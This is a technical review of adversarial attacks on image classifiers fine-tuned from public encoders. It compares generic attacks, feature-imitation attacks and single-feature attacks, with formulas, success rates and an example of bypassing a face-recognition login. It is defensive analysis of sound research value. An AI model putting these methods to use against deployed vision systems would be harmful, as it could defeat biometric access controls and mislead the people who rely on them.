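The figures in the table date from 2018 to 2022, and some of the networks are older, so the results are best read as historical. There are few newer figures to replace them, partly because popular encoders often have no labels to attack, so researchers now tend to measure attacks on the encoder's features.

In 2026, Lei and colleagues compared their own feature-based attack with two baselines, UAP and UAPGD (their name for UAPEPGD). They used CIFAR10 as the attacker's images, six self-supervised encoders as the teachers and STL10 as the student's task. Their attack did better than both baselines in every setting, but a weaker attack can still be dangerous. The encoders were also small ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10. For CLIP, a larger model trained on images and text, Lei and colleagues reported results only for their own attack.

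Recent work on defences doesn't measure generic attacks either. Lei, Yang and Zhang cite an earlier defence, Gen-AF, that raised students' accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered their accuracy on clean images from 81.99% to 68.69%. The 35.58% figure shows that attacks made using the teacher can do serious damage to undefended students, but those attacks were designed to keep working on an unknown task, so they weren't generic.

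It is therefore fair to say that attacks transfer poorly when they make the smallest change that fools the teacher and the teacher's labels differ from the student's. The broader claim that generic attacks transfer poorly was already doubtful by 2020, and the newer studies don't make it more credible. The transfer rate for current large encoders is not well established.

A modest success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each altered photograph has a 16% chance of fooling the student and the attempts are independent, an attacker who submits ten has about an 83% chance that at least one works. At a rate of 0.3%, the chance is about 3%. Real attempts on one student are unlikely to be fully independent, so ten photographs of the same object would probably help less. Even so, a developer who relies on the 2018 figure could badly underestimate the risk from an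 attacker who uses FGSM and can submit several photographs.

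## Why does an attack on the teacher's output lose its force on the student?

A generic attack can fool the teacher almost every time and the student hardly ever. Published work suggests three reasons for this, and the way the Carlini-Wagner attack works suggests another:

- The student has a new head, so the boundaries between its labels are not where the teacher's are. This is Wang and colleagues' own explanation of their result.
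- An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the teacher's boundary, which may be far from the student's.
- Fine-tuning moves the encoder's weights, so an image no longer produces the features it produced in the teacher.
- The teacher's training images and the student's images have different statistics, such as average brightness and contrast, so a perturbation that suits one set may not suit the other.

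Several of these causes can be present at once, but some students lack one of them. For example, a student with a frozen encoder has no weight changes. Comparing such students helps to separate the causes.

### A worked example with two boundaries

If the developer trains only the head, the teacher and student compute the same feature vector for every image. A single-layer head scores each label with a weighted sum of the features, so the boundary between any two labels is flat. The margin is the feature vector's signed distance from that boundary, positive while the answer is correct and negative once the vector has crossed.

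The teacher's margin grows fastest in direction u, and the student's in direction w. Both are unit vectors, meaning arrows of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Let the cosine be 0.1, the teacher's margin 2 and the student's margin 1. An attack on the teacher's output pushes the features against u. After s units of movement, the margins are

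$$m_{\text{teacher}} = 2 - s \qquad\text{and}\qquad m_{\text{student}} = 1 - 0.1\,s$$

At s = 2 the features reach the teacher's boundary, but the student's margin is still 0.8. Pushing further in the same direction flips the student only after more than 10 units in total, over five times the distance to the teacher's boundary. An attacker who knew w could flip the student with slightly more than 1 unit by pushing the features directly against w.

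The result depends heavily on the cosine:

| Cosine between u and w | Student's margin when the features reach the teacher's boundary | Distance at which the features reach the student's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.1 units |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 units |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10 units |
| 0 | 1.0 | Never |
| −0.1 | 1.2 | Never, since the margin grows |

The cosine of 0.1 is only an illustration. In a space of 4,096 features, like that of VGG-Face, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, which would raise the 10 units to 64. Real heads are unlikely to be completely unrelated, especially when both distinguish faces.

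Now suppose the attacker moves the features towards those of a target image instead. The student's margin for the target is −1, meaning that the target lies 1 unit beyond the boundary. If the attacker covers a fraction a of the way, the student's margin becomes

$$(1-a)\cdot 1 + a\cdot(-1) = 1-2a$$

The student's prediction flips once a exceeds one half, regardless of the cosine. The attacker doesn't need to know u or w, because the target's features already lie on the right side of the student's boundary, which the attacker has never seen.

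The example leaves out two complications. An attacker can change the features only by changing pixels, and the permitted changes may not be enough to move the features 10 units. Any change that pushes the features against u also moves them in other directions. A student with 65 labels has 64 boundaries between the correct label and the others, so a large enough movement in those other directions may cross one by accident.

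### What the face and iris students rule out

Wang and colleagues trained only the heads of the face and iris students, so changes to the encoder's weights can't explain why the attacks failed on them.

The face student also makes different data an unlikely explanation. The generic attack failed there too, even though the teacher had learned from photographs of faces and the student classified photographs of other faces. The two remaining explanations are the new head and the small size of the change.

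The iris student suggests that size mattered. It was extremely sensitive to noise. When Wang and colleagues dropped a random 2% of the pixels, its accuracy fell from 88.27% to 51.93%, even with a majority vote over three tries per image.

Carlini-Wagner changes of the usual size would have disturbed the student as noise does, even if the new head's boundaries were unrelated to the teacher's. The changes were therefore probably very small, but this is only an inference. A less likely explanation is that the student was sensitive to most disturbances but not to the patterns this attack produced.

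The argument doesn't apply to the face student, which wasn't unusually sensitive to noise. The attack's failure on that student is consistent with a cosine near zero, a very small change, or both.

### Larger changes can fail too

If stopping early were the whole problem, an attack with a fixed budget should succeed. Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020) provide a test in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*. They fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on each of three datasets and attacked the students with images made on the teachers, changing each pixel by up to 10 of 255 levels. They used two generic attacks, FGSM and MI-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step with momentum. They also tried their own attack, which disturbs all of the teacher's raw scores (its logits) and isn't designed to change a particular label.

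| Images given to the four CIFAR-10 students | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.0% |
| FGSM | 10.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 11.0% |
| Attack on all the teacher's scores | 26.0% |

The first row is an error rate. Huan and colleagues define the other rows as the share of images whose predicted label changes, but the FGSM figures are so close to the clean error rate that they probably count all errors. FGSM raised the rate only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points above the clean error rate across the three datasets.

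A generic attack can use a large budget and still have almost no effect on a student. MI-FGSM and the attack on the scores both take several steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain the difference between them. The attack's objective seems to matter, as the worked example implies. An attack on one label pushes the features mostly in a direction that matters to the teacher, while an attack on all 1,000 scores disturbs them in many directions, some of which are likely to matter to the student.

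Huan and colleagues give another reason for attacking the scores. The gradient of the loss can shrink towards zero as it passes back through a deep network, which would make label-based attacks weak for purely numerical reasons. They don't report how well FGSM fooled the teachers, so their results can't rule out this explanation. They also fine-tuned the students, so their results don't separate the effect of the new head from the effect of changes in the encoder.

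Fixed-budget attacks don't always fail. Huang and Chen's FGSM images and Ban and Dong's universal perturbations did better, so perturbation size is only part of the explanation.

### What happens when the labels are the same

In the handwritten-digit experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the teacher and student shared the same ten labels, which removes much of the difference between their heads. The paper mentions leaving out the final layer only for models that start from ImageNet, so the digit student apparently inherited the teacher's head as well. In the worked example, this corresponds to a student whose w starts equal to u and moves away from it during fine-tuning. A cosine close to 1 would produce the high success rate they found with FGSM.

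Shared labels can't have been enough for the attack to transfer, though, since it did much worse when the second network hadn't inherited the first one's weights. Two networks can label the same images "7" and still rely on different directions in their feature spaces.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a teacher's adversarial images can't be used directly against a student with different labels. They say, for instance, that images made on an ImageNet model cannot attack a student with ten classes because the labels don't match. They designed their experiments around this assumption and didn't test it. It is too strong for untargeted attacks, since Ban and Dong's universal perturbations caused many errors across different label sets.

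### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Ban and Dong call the effect of changed weights "fine-tuning deviation", and they measured it layer by layer. They subtracted each layer's pre-trained weights from its fine-tuned weights and took the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|W' - W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(W'_{ij}-W_{ij})^2}$$

They then scaled the results to run from 0 to 1. In two ResNets and a vision transformer, higher layers changed more than lower ones. They argue that low layers change less because they detect edges and textures, which nearly all photographs contain, while high layers represent the content of the original task. An attack on the teacher's scores depends on every layer, including those that change most.

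The measurement has a weakness for the ResNets, because the Frobenius norm grows with the number of weights. In a standard ResNet-50, the first layer has 9,408 weights, and a large layer near the top has about 2.36 million. If fine-tuning changed every weight in both layers by 0.001, the norm of the change would be 0.097 for the first layer and 1.536 for the larger one, almost 16 times as much. Ban and Dong don't describe a correction for this. The result for the transformer is more convincing, since its blocks are all the same size.

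A large change in weights doesn't necessarily produce a large change in features, because a change in a late layer may hardly affect the features the student uses. Even a small change in an early layer propagates through every later layer.

The consequences for an attack are easier to see in Zheng and colleagues' results. They ran the same attacks on students that had been through full fine-tuning, LoRA or AdaptFormer, a method that attaches small adapters alongside a transformer's existing layers. The last two keep the pre-trained weights fixed. The error rates below are for Ban and Dong's own attack, which targets low layers, averaged over ten datasets:

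| Teacher's pre-training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of images | 94.74% | 95.39% | 95.01% |
| DINO, which learns without labels from altered copies of images | 23.02% | 48.65% | 56.65% |
| AugReg, which uses labels | 34.39% | 45.63% | 47.83% |

For the DINO and AugReg teachers, the attack was clearly weaker when fine-tuning updated all the weights, which is good evidence that changes in the encoder can weaken an attack. LoRA and AdaptFormer also change the features, so the gap may understate how much these changes matter. For MAE, full fine-tuning made almost no difference, perhaps because the attack already caused errors on nearly every image.

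Low layers are stable during fine-tuning, but they aren't always the best target for an attack. With full fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues found that the most vulnerable layers were the first three for MAE, the seventh to ninth for DINO and the last two for AugReg. If weight changes were the main obstacle, attacks on AugReg's last layers should have been the weakest. A layer that changes during fine-tuning can still be a good target if the attack disturbs it severely enough.

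Full fine-tuning can also leave a student close to its teacher. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial to build a classifier of ants and bees, training all the weights for 25 rounds at a low learning rate. Their attack on the features succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when only the head was trained. They attribute this to how little the weights had changed. But all these results concern attacks on features, and none measures how much changing the weights weakens an attack on the teacher's labels.

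### Different image statistics

The other obstacle Ban and Dong name is "datasets deviation". They plotted the mean and standard deviation of several datasets and found that these varied considerably. Many networks rescale internal values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, so the same perturbation can be relatively weak on one dataset and strong on another. For example, a change of 0.05 is one fifth of a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 0.25, but half of one if it is 0.1.

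To counter this, they computed a perturbation on random noise as well as on ImageNet photographs. They varied the mean and standard deviation of the noise so that the perturbation wouldn't depend on ImageNet's values. Adding the noise raised the average error of students built on ResNet-101 from 66.89% to 72.20%, and of those built on the transformer from 94.00% to 95.30%. For ResNet-50, the printed average without noise is also 66.89%, but the ten results in that row average 71.16%, so the rise to 77.80% was about 6.6 points, not the 10.9 the table implies.

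These gains suggest that dataset statistics have some effect, but the evidence is weak. A single dataset, on which error rose from 61.57% to 94.99%, accounts for more than half of the ResNet-101 gain, and the attack did slightly worse on four of the ten. Adding noise can also make a perturbation more general in ways unrelated to brightness or contrast. The experiment tested an attack on features, so it doesn't show how much dataset statistics weaken attacks on labels.

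This problem affects universal perturbations most, because the attacker computes them on one set of images and uses them on another. An attacker who tailors each perturbation to the student's own image avoids most of the problem, but the teacher may still behave oddly on an unfamiliar image. For example, ImageNet has no label for an iris, so an attack on the teacher's output starts from a label that has little to do with the picture.

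### Are the student's scores weighted sums of the teacher's?

Huan and colleagues propose a "mapping connection" that seems to contradict the new-head explanation. They suggest that each of the student's raw scores may be roughly a weighted sum of the teacher's. If so, a disturbance in the teacher's output should usually carry over to the student's.

Their evidence is limited. They ran a private collection of insurance documents through a DenseNet-169 trained on ImageNet, which had no labels for such images. The network labeled 35% of the chat record images "caldron", and in every document category they tested, more than 20% of the images received the same label. With 1,000 labels available, this is far from random and shows that the teacher responds consistently to similar images, but it doesn't show that anyone could calculate the student's scores from the teacher's.

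For a frozen encoder, simple algebra shows when the claim would be true. Let φ be the feature vector, A the weights of the teacher's head and B those of the student's head. Leaving out the constant terms, the scores are

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = A\varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{\text{student}} = B\varphi$$

The student's scores are weighted sums of the teacher's for every possible feature vector only if B = MA for some matrix M. VGG-16 has 4,096 features and 1,000 ImageNet labels, so at least 3,096 independent feature directions have no effect on the teacher's scores, but a student's head can use them. GoogLeNet has 1,024 features, which leaves as few as 24 such directions, so the mapping could be much closer to exact. Yet Huan and colleagues' attack did about equally well on both networks, with 25.26% for GoogLeNet and 24.37% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They had fine-tuned the students, so the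 comparison is only suggestive.

Even an exact mapping from the teacher's scores to the student's wouldn't make a generic attack work. Suppose the student's margin gives a weight of 0.1 to the difference between the teacher's two highest scores and otherwise depends on the remaining 998. An attack that lowers that difference by 2 and leaves the remaining scores unchanged reduces the student's margin by only 0.2, as in the worked example. The mapping helps explain why disturbing all the teacher's scores works better than changing its label, and it is consistent with a new head making the label a poor target.

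### A theorem about mismatched gradients

*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the effects of a new head and of changed weights as a difference between gradients. The paper is about video models, but the derivation applies to any network made of successive blocks.

For each block i, let J_i be its Jacobian in the teacher, the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the block's input on its output. Fine-tuning adds K_i to it. If g is the gradient of the loss at the last block's output, the chain rule gives the difference between the gradients that the student and teacher would supply to an attacker:

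$$g\left(\prod_{i}(J_i+K_i)-\prod_{i}J_i\right)$$

With two blocks, the bracket expands to

$$J_2K_1+K_2J_1+K_2K_1$$

If fine-tuning changes only the upper block, K_1 is zero but K_2J_1 remains. Changing only the upper layers can therefore alter the direction in which an attacker should move the pixels. For a frozen encoder, Lu and colleagues derive a similar expression in which the only difference comes from the head.

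The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The teacher and student have the same blocks in the same order, and fine-tuning adds a term to each.
- The loss has the same gradient g in both models.
- The proof evaluates both sets of Jacobians at the student's intermediate features, although the teacher's own features would generally differ after the first changed block.
- In the frozen case, the new head equals the old head plus a correction, which requires both to have the same number of outputs.

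The addition in each block is not restrictive, because K_i can stand for whatever has changed. The assumption about g is more restrictive, since a teacher and student with different labels normally have different losses. The condition on the heads excludes Wang and colleagues' face student, which had 65 outputs while its teacher had 2,622.

A difference between gradients doesn't imply that an attack will fail, either. If 16 blocks each pass on a single number and fine-tuning increases each slope by 5%, the final gradient becomes 1.05^16, or about 2.18, times as large. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it would make the same change to the input. Only a change in direction matters here, and the theorem limits neither that change nor the attack's success rate. The theorem is best read as explaining where a mismatch can arise, and Lu and colleagues use it to motivate their own attack.

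### Experiments that would separate the causes

A researcher could isolate each cause by starting with one labelled teacher and changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep fixed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head | The labels of the same photographs, with a new head for each set | Encoder, photographs and size of the perturbation | Success falls as the cosine between u and w falls |
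| Smallest change | The Carlini-Wagner margin κ, up to the full budget | Teacher, student and photographs | Success rises with size and exceeds that of random noise of the same size |
| Changed weights | The amount of training the encoder receives, with the teacher's head locked in place | Labels, photographs and perturbations | Success falls as the features move away from the teacher's |
| Different statistics | The brightness and contrast of the student's images, to match the teacher's | Both models and a universal perturbation | Success rises after the adjustment |

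Relabelling the same photographs matters in the first test because it changes the student's boundaries without changing the photographs themselves. For example, a researcher could sort pictures of birds by habitat instead of species. With a frozen encoder, the cosine is easy to calculate from the two heads' weights. In the test on changed weights, the student must keep the teacher's labels, since otherwise the old head would be useless.

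Each test should count only images that the student classified correctly beforehand. The last test should count only those it classifies correctly both before and after the brightness adjustment, because the adjustment could cause errors without any attack.

The first two tests also need to be run together. In the worked example, the smallest perturbation is enough at a cosine of 0.9, but at 0.1 the attacker needs one five times as large. An experiment that varied only the head at a tiny perturbation size, or only the perturbation size with one unusual head, could give misleading results about both.

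Wang and colleagues' face student would be a good first test case because its encoder is frozen and it tolerates noise fairly well. Someone could repeat the Carlini-Wagner attack on the teacher with increasing values of κ until the changes reached the feature attack's budget. If fewer than 0.3% of the images still fooled the student, the new head would be enough to explain the failure. If the success rate rose well above that of equally large random noise, the original attack would have failed mostly because it stopped too soon.

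## How do attacks that imitate a target's internal features work, and when do they fail?

The 2018 attack by Wang and colleagues changes an image so that its internal features move closer to those of a target image. It made the face and iris students predict the chosen label more than 90% of the time, although the Carlini-Wagner attack on the teacher had almost never fooled them. On the flower student, whose developer had retrained every layer, it succeeded about 1% of the time.

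### The objective

The attacker starts with the teacher, a source image x_s to alter, and a target image x_t from the class they want the student to choose. T_K(x) denotes the values that layer K of the teacher produces for an image x. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'}\; D\big(T_K(x'),\,T_K(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x_s)<P$$

D is the L2 distance between the two sets of features, d is the visible change measured in DSSIM, and P is the budget. The procedure has four steps:

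1. Choose a layer K, ideally the last one the developer froze.
2. Run the target image through the teacher and record the output of layer K.
3. Run the source image through the same layers, measure the gap between the two outputs, and adjust the pixels to shrink it.
4. Repeat the adjustment 2,000 times, then submit the result to the student.

Like Carlini and Wagner, Wang and colleagues turn the hard condition into a penalty:

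$$\min_{x'}\; D\big(T_K(x'),T_K(x_t)\big)+\lambda\,\big(\max(d(x',x_s)-P,\;0)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows quickly outside it. A large λ keeps the image close to the limit. Processing one pair of images took about two minutes on a single graphics card.

### Why an exact match settles the label

If the developer froze the first K layers, the student is S(x) = h(T_K(x)), where h stands for all the later layers, including the new head. An altered image that reproduces the target's features exactly must then get the target's label:

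$$T_K(x')=T_K(x_t)\;\Rightarrow\; S(x')=h\big(T_K(x')\big)=h\big(T_K(x_t)\big)=S(x_t)$$

The later layers receive identical inputs, so they produce identical outputs. This holds regardless of how many later layers there are or what data the developer trained them on, so the attacker doesn't need to know h.

The argument requires the teacher and the student to have the same layers up to K, and the later layers to receive only the output of layer K. Networks such as ResNet50 have shortcuts that carry values past several layers, but each shortcut stays within a block, so the attacker can match the output of a whole block instead.

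The attacker gets whatever label the student gives the target image. If the student labels a photograph of Alice as Bob, an image that perfectly matches its internal features will also be labelled Bob. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that the student had classified correctly.

### What a partial match leaves open

The budget rarely allows an exact match. Let m(z) be the target label's score minus the highest other score when the later layers receive features z, and suppose that moving z by one unit changes m by at most Λ. A gap of r can then lower m by at most Λr, so the altered image is certain to get the target's label only if

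$$\|T_K(x')-T_K(x_t)\| < \frac{m(T_K(x_t))}{\Lambda}$$

For example, if the target's margin is 6 and Λ is 2, any gap below 3 is small enough. With a gap of 5, the margin could fall to −4 or hardly change, depending on the gap's direction. The attacker can measure the gap on the teacher, but the margin and Λ depend on the student's own layers. The attacker therefore knows which of two altered images matches the target better, but not whether either match is close enough.

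The number of retrained layers after K also matters. If each of six layers can double a gap in its input, a small gap at layer K could become 64 times as large at the output. If the developer trains only the head, the gap can grow in just one layer.

The remaining gap probably doesn't point in a random direction, because the optimisation starts from the source's features and moves towards the target's. In the earlier example with one flat boundary, covering more than half the distance was enough. But with 65 people to choose from, features between the source's and the target's may fall in a third person's region. The attack would then fail as a targeted attack but succeed as an untargeted one.

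### Five guides for an untargeted attack

In the untargeted version, the attacker has five target images as guides and solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\min_{i}\; D\big(T_K(x'),\,T_K(x_{t_i})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x',x_s)<P$$

The attacker runs five targeted attacks on the same source image and keeps the result whose internal features are closest to its target's. The attacker needs only the teacher to make this choice, and so still submits a single image to the student.

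### Success on the four students

For each student, Wang and colleagues measured the targeted rate, which counts only images that got the target's label, on 1,000 random pairs of source and target images. They measured the untargeted rate on 1,000 source images with five guides each.

| Student | Frozen layers | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 0.003 | 92.6% | 100% |
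| Irises | 15 of 16 | 0.005 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 0.01 or 0.005 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The face result is strong partly because the source and target faces were paired at random, so the attacker often had to match an actor to an actress, or to a face with different lighting or skin tone. An attacker who chose a source that already resembled the target would probably do better.

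The paper gives the perturbation budget for traffic signs as 0.01 with the main results and under the sample images, but as 0.005 in the comparison of layers. The reported success rates are identical, so one of these budgets is presumably a mistake, and it's unclear whether the traffic sign attack needed the same budget as the iris attack or twice as much.

The two traffic sign rates are far apart, which fits the idea that a partial match often moves an image out of its own class without moving it into the target's. The flower student shows the same pattern more strongly. If 37% of altered flower images were misclassified and the errors spread evenly over the other 101 labels, about four in 1,000 would reach the target by chance. The actual figure was 11 in 1,000, so the attack had very little control over the label.

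It is also hard to tell how much of the 37.25% comes from imitation. The paper says that only the iris student is sensitive to noise, but it doesn't report how often random changes of the same size fooled the flower student.

### Why success peaks at the last frozen layer

An attacker who doesn't know how many layers the developer froze may choose the wrong layer K to attack. Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking the teacher's layers one at a time.

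- On the face student, targeted success was at least 88.4% when they attacked layer 13 or deeper and at most 1.2% at layer 10 or shallower.
- On the iris student, targeted success was at least 95.9% from layer 13 onwards and below 40% at layer 10 or shallower.
- On the traffic sign student, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and fell on both sides.
- On the flower student, success was low at every layer.

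The exact-match argument applies to every frozen layer, so an attack on layer 5 of the face student would work if the match were perfect. But shallow layers respond to edges and lines, and reproducing the target's edges means copying much of the target image into the source image. Deeper layers discard this detail, so two images that look different can have similar features there. An attack with a small perturbation budget can therefore match the target more closely at a deep layer.

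The best layer for the attacker to match is the deepest one that the teacher and student still share. Beyond the last frozen layer, the attacker is matching features that the student no longer computes.

### When full fine-tuning doesn't help

Wang and colleagues' tests on students built from public tutorials complicate the idea that full fine-tuning protects a student, which the four main experiments seem to suggest. The table compares these students with the flower student from the main experiments.

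| Source of the training recipe | Teacher | Task | Layers trained | Budget (DSSIM) | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 kinds of flower | Head only | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | VGG16 | 102 kinds of flower | Head only | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | Head only | 0.001 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | All | 0.001 | 87.4% |
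| Main experiment | ResNet50 | 102 kinds of flower | All | 0.003 | 1.1% |

The CNTK student recognised the same 102 kinds of flower as the student in the main experiment, and the attack used the same budget. Targeted success was 99.4% against the CNTK student, which had only its head trained, and 1.1% against the main student, which had every layer trained. The flower task therefore isn't inherently resistant to the attack. The two students had different teachers, so the training method may not explain the whole gap. CNTK's default recipe was full fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues switched to training only the head before they ran the attack, so the 99.4% doesn't apply to the default.

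Wang and colleagues attribute the fully fine-tuned PyTorch student's vulnerability to how little its weights changed during fine-tuning. The flower student's weights could change far more, because it trained for 150 passes over the data instead of 25, at ten times the learning rate.

But comparing 87.4% with 1.1% exaggerates the difference. With only two labels, any ant the student misclassifies is labeled a bee, so every error counts as a targeted success. The flower student's untargeted rate of 37.25% is a fairer comparison. The gap is still wide, even though the attack on the ants and bees used a third of the budget.

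Wang and colleagues didn't measure how far the weights moved. A later experiment did, using an attack that doesn't need a target image.

### Driving a single feature

Rezaei and Liu make one of the teacher's features very large while keeping all the others at zero or below. With F(x)_i as the teacher's feature i for an image x, they minimise

$$L=\gamma\,\big(F(x)_i-1000\big)^2+\beta\sum_{l\neq i}\text{relu}\big(F(x)_l\big)^2$$

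The relu function replaces negative numbers with zero. The teacher applies the same function after this layer, so the attacker only has to suppress positive values. Rezaei and Liu set γ to 1 and β to 0.01, which puts most of the weight on the chosen feature.

The attack relies on the head being a weighted sum. Suppose a student has two labels whose weights for feature i differ by 0.01. If the feature's value is a and all the others are zero, the confidence in the favoured label is

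$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01a}}$$

This is 56% at a = 24 and above 99.99% at a = 1,000. A tiny difference in weights is therefore enough if the feature is large, and the attacker doesn't need to know which label has the larger weight.

When a face-recognition student model had five people to recognise, it classified 87.82% of the crafted images as one of them with at least 99% confidence. With 20 people, the figure was 79.16%. An attacker who only wants to get past a login can therefore expect the first image to work most of the time.

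Triggering a particular person takes more images. It took about 48 images on average to trigger all five people at least once, and 413 to trigger all 20. When some of the 20 had many more training photographs than others, it took 2,836, because the people with few photographs were much harder to trigger.

The student model had to match every face, even a stranger's, to one of its enrolled people, so the attack's success rates need a baseline. With no attack, random photographs of other faces produced a confident match 12.60% of the time. The attack succeeds much more often, but an access system that confidently misidentifies strangers this often is already weak.

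Rezaei and Liu also set no limit on how much the image could change. They could start from a blank picture, random pixels or a celebrity's face, with similar results. Their images show that an unattended system can be fooled, but they aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense of slightly altered inputs.

The attack also depends on abnormally large feature values. In ordinary photographs of faces, the largest feature averaged 23.86 and never exceeded 47.22. When Rezaei and Liu lowered the target value from 1,000 to 200, the reported success rate fell to 0.27%, and at 50 it was 0.0007%. These figures may be fractions misprinted as percentages, since a single success among 4,096 images would be 0.024%. If so, the success rate at 50 would still be only 0.07%.

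### Measuring how far a student has moved from its teacher

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) tested Rezaei and Liu's attack, with a limit on the perturbation, against students trained in different ways. The teacher was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the attacker altered real test images using only the teacher. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the student misclassified after the attack.

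| Training | Dog breeds | Birds | Human actions | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 96.06% | 96.47% | 92.49% | 88.95% | 86.40% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.36% | 50.33% | 73.75% | 54.75% | 14.07% |
| Full fine-tuning, features held close to the teacher's | 95.65% | 58.83% | 93.51% | 79.71% | 43.65% |
| Random starting weights, features held close to the teacher's | 37.93% | 7.28% | 60.83% | 38.48% | 14.30% |
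| Random starting weights, no use of the teacher | 5.99% | 6.14% | 5.82% | 6.73% | 3.00% |

Results for fully fine-tuned students range from 14.07% to 89.36%, so the fine-tuning method alone is a poor predictor of a student's vulnerability. The student trained on dog photographs may have stayed close to its teacher because all of those photographs were in ImageNet, which left it little new to learn.

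Chin and colleagues measured each student's distance from the teacher both as the L2 distance between their weights and as the distance between their features on the training images, averaged over several layers. The attacks succeeded less often as either distance grew. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of the PyTorch result, although the correlation alone can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the task.

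The two rows with features held close to the teacher's are better evidence, because Chin and colleagues changed the training while keeping the task fixed. They penalised any difference between the student's features and the teacher's. The penalty raised the attack's success on all five fully fine-tuned students. It also raised success on all five students that started from random weights, though only slightly for birds.

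The attack fooled one of the students with random starting weights 60.83% of the time, even though these students had inherited none of the teacher's weights. Weight distance therefore can't fully explain the attack's success. The most important factor is probably whether the student still computes features similar to the teacher's, and small weight changes are one common reason it does.

The budget was very large, at 0.4 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale (102 of 255 levels), so the changes could be easy to see. But the same attack on the same teacher fooled students that didn't use the teacher at most 6.73% of the time, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the high rates. A test with a smaller budget would better measure the risk when a person also looks at the image.

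### Attacks without the student's head

*Headless Horseman* introduced two attacks in 2020 that work without the student's head. They differ in what they use in its place.

The centroid attack needs labelled images from the student's task. For each class y, the attacker averages the encoder's features over that class to get a centroid μ_y. The distances from an image's features to the centroids then stand in for the head's scores:

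$$d_y(x)=\|f(x)-\mu_y\|$$

Treating a distance as a score gives the farthest class the highest score. The attacker therefore minimises the usual training loss for the correct label, which pushes the features away from the correct centroid and towards the others. (The printed formula maximises the loss, but this would do the opposite, and the paper's explanation describes minimising it.)

In the main test, the attacker's network and the victim were both ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR10 from different random starts. With a budget of 8 out of 255 levels, the centroid attack cut the victim's accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for PGD using the attacker's own head. With a budget of 4 levels, the accuracies were 37.64% and 35.24%. So the head adds little once the attacker has suitable features and labelled data. But both networks had learned the same task, so the result doesn't show that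 a teacher's features would work as well against a student trained on a new task.

The label-blind attack requires no data from the student's task. The attacker runs an image through the public teacher, including its ImageNet head, and picks one of the labels the teacher ranks highly. PGD then pushes the image towards that label. The attack therefore uses a head, despite the paper's title. It is an ordinary targeted attack on the teacher's labels, so its design is generic even though it is meant to fool a student.

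The student in this test had a frozen encoder and a new head for CIFAR10. Its error rose from 22.10% to 66.19% under the attack, while random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%. Of the images it had classified correctly, the student misclassified at least 57% under the attack and at least 29% under noise. The direction of the perturbation clearly mattered, but roughly half of the damage could have come from its size.

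This is further evidence that a generic attack that uses its full perturbation budget, here 8 levels per pixel, can succeed on a student with a new head. Targeted attacks also worked better when the teacher already assigned the target label a high probability, which suggests that features easy to change for one task are often easy to exploit in another.

The paper describes the student as a ResNet50 but the network under attack as "the same" ResNet18. This seems more likely to be a naming error than a real difference. If the networks did differ, the attack would have transferred between separate encoders, which would be a stronger result.

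### Retests on newer encoders

Recent papers on public encoders mostly push an image's features away from where they started, without choosing a destination. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, use PGD to maximise

$$1-\cos\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)$$

where f is the encoder and x′ the altered image. The attack turns the features as far from their original direction as the budget allows. It needs neither a target image nor a head. However, the attacker can't choose the label, and the exact-match argument no longer applies, because a large change in features might still leave the student's answer the same.

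Researchers built 352 students from 21 self-supervised encoders, including two transformers trained with DINO, and trained either the head alone or all the weights. They report that the attack on the encoder came close to white-box success and was highly effective with both kinds of training. This conflicts with a simple reading of the 2018 flower result, which is that full fine-tuning protects the student.

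The comparison with attackers who have other kinds of access is less convincing. The paper concludes that the attack beats strong query-based methods, but it allowed those methods only 10 queries per image. It also finds that an attacker with only the encoder does about as well as one who knows everything about the student's training except its weights. But the second attacker's own models came from the same public encoder, so the test doesn't isolate the value of having it.

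The average results also vary widely by task. For one DINO transformer, attacks led to errors on 63.37% of CIFAR10 images but only 26.56% of flower images. These figures include any mistakes the students would have made without an attack, so the difference partly depends on their clean accuracy.

In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) apply a similar attack to 18 encoders, including DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO. They first subtract the average feature vector because some encoders give all images a large shared component, which can push the cosine similarity of two unrelated images close to 1 and obscure most real differences. They also define a version that moves the features toward a chosen target, but they evaluate only the untargeted one.

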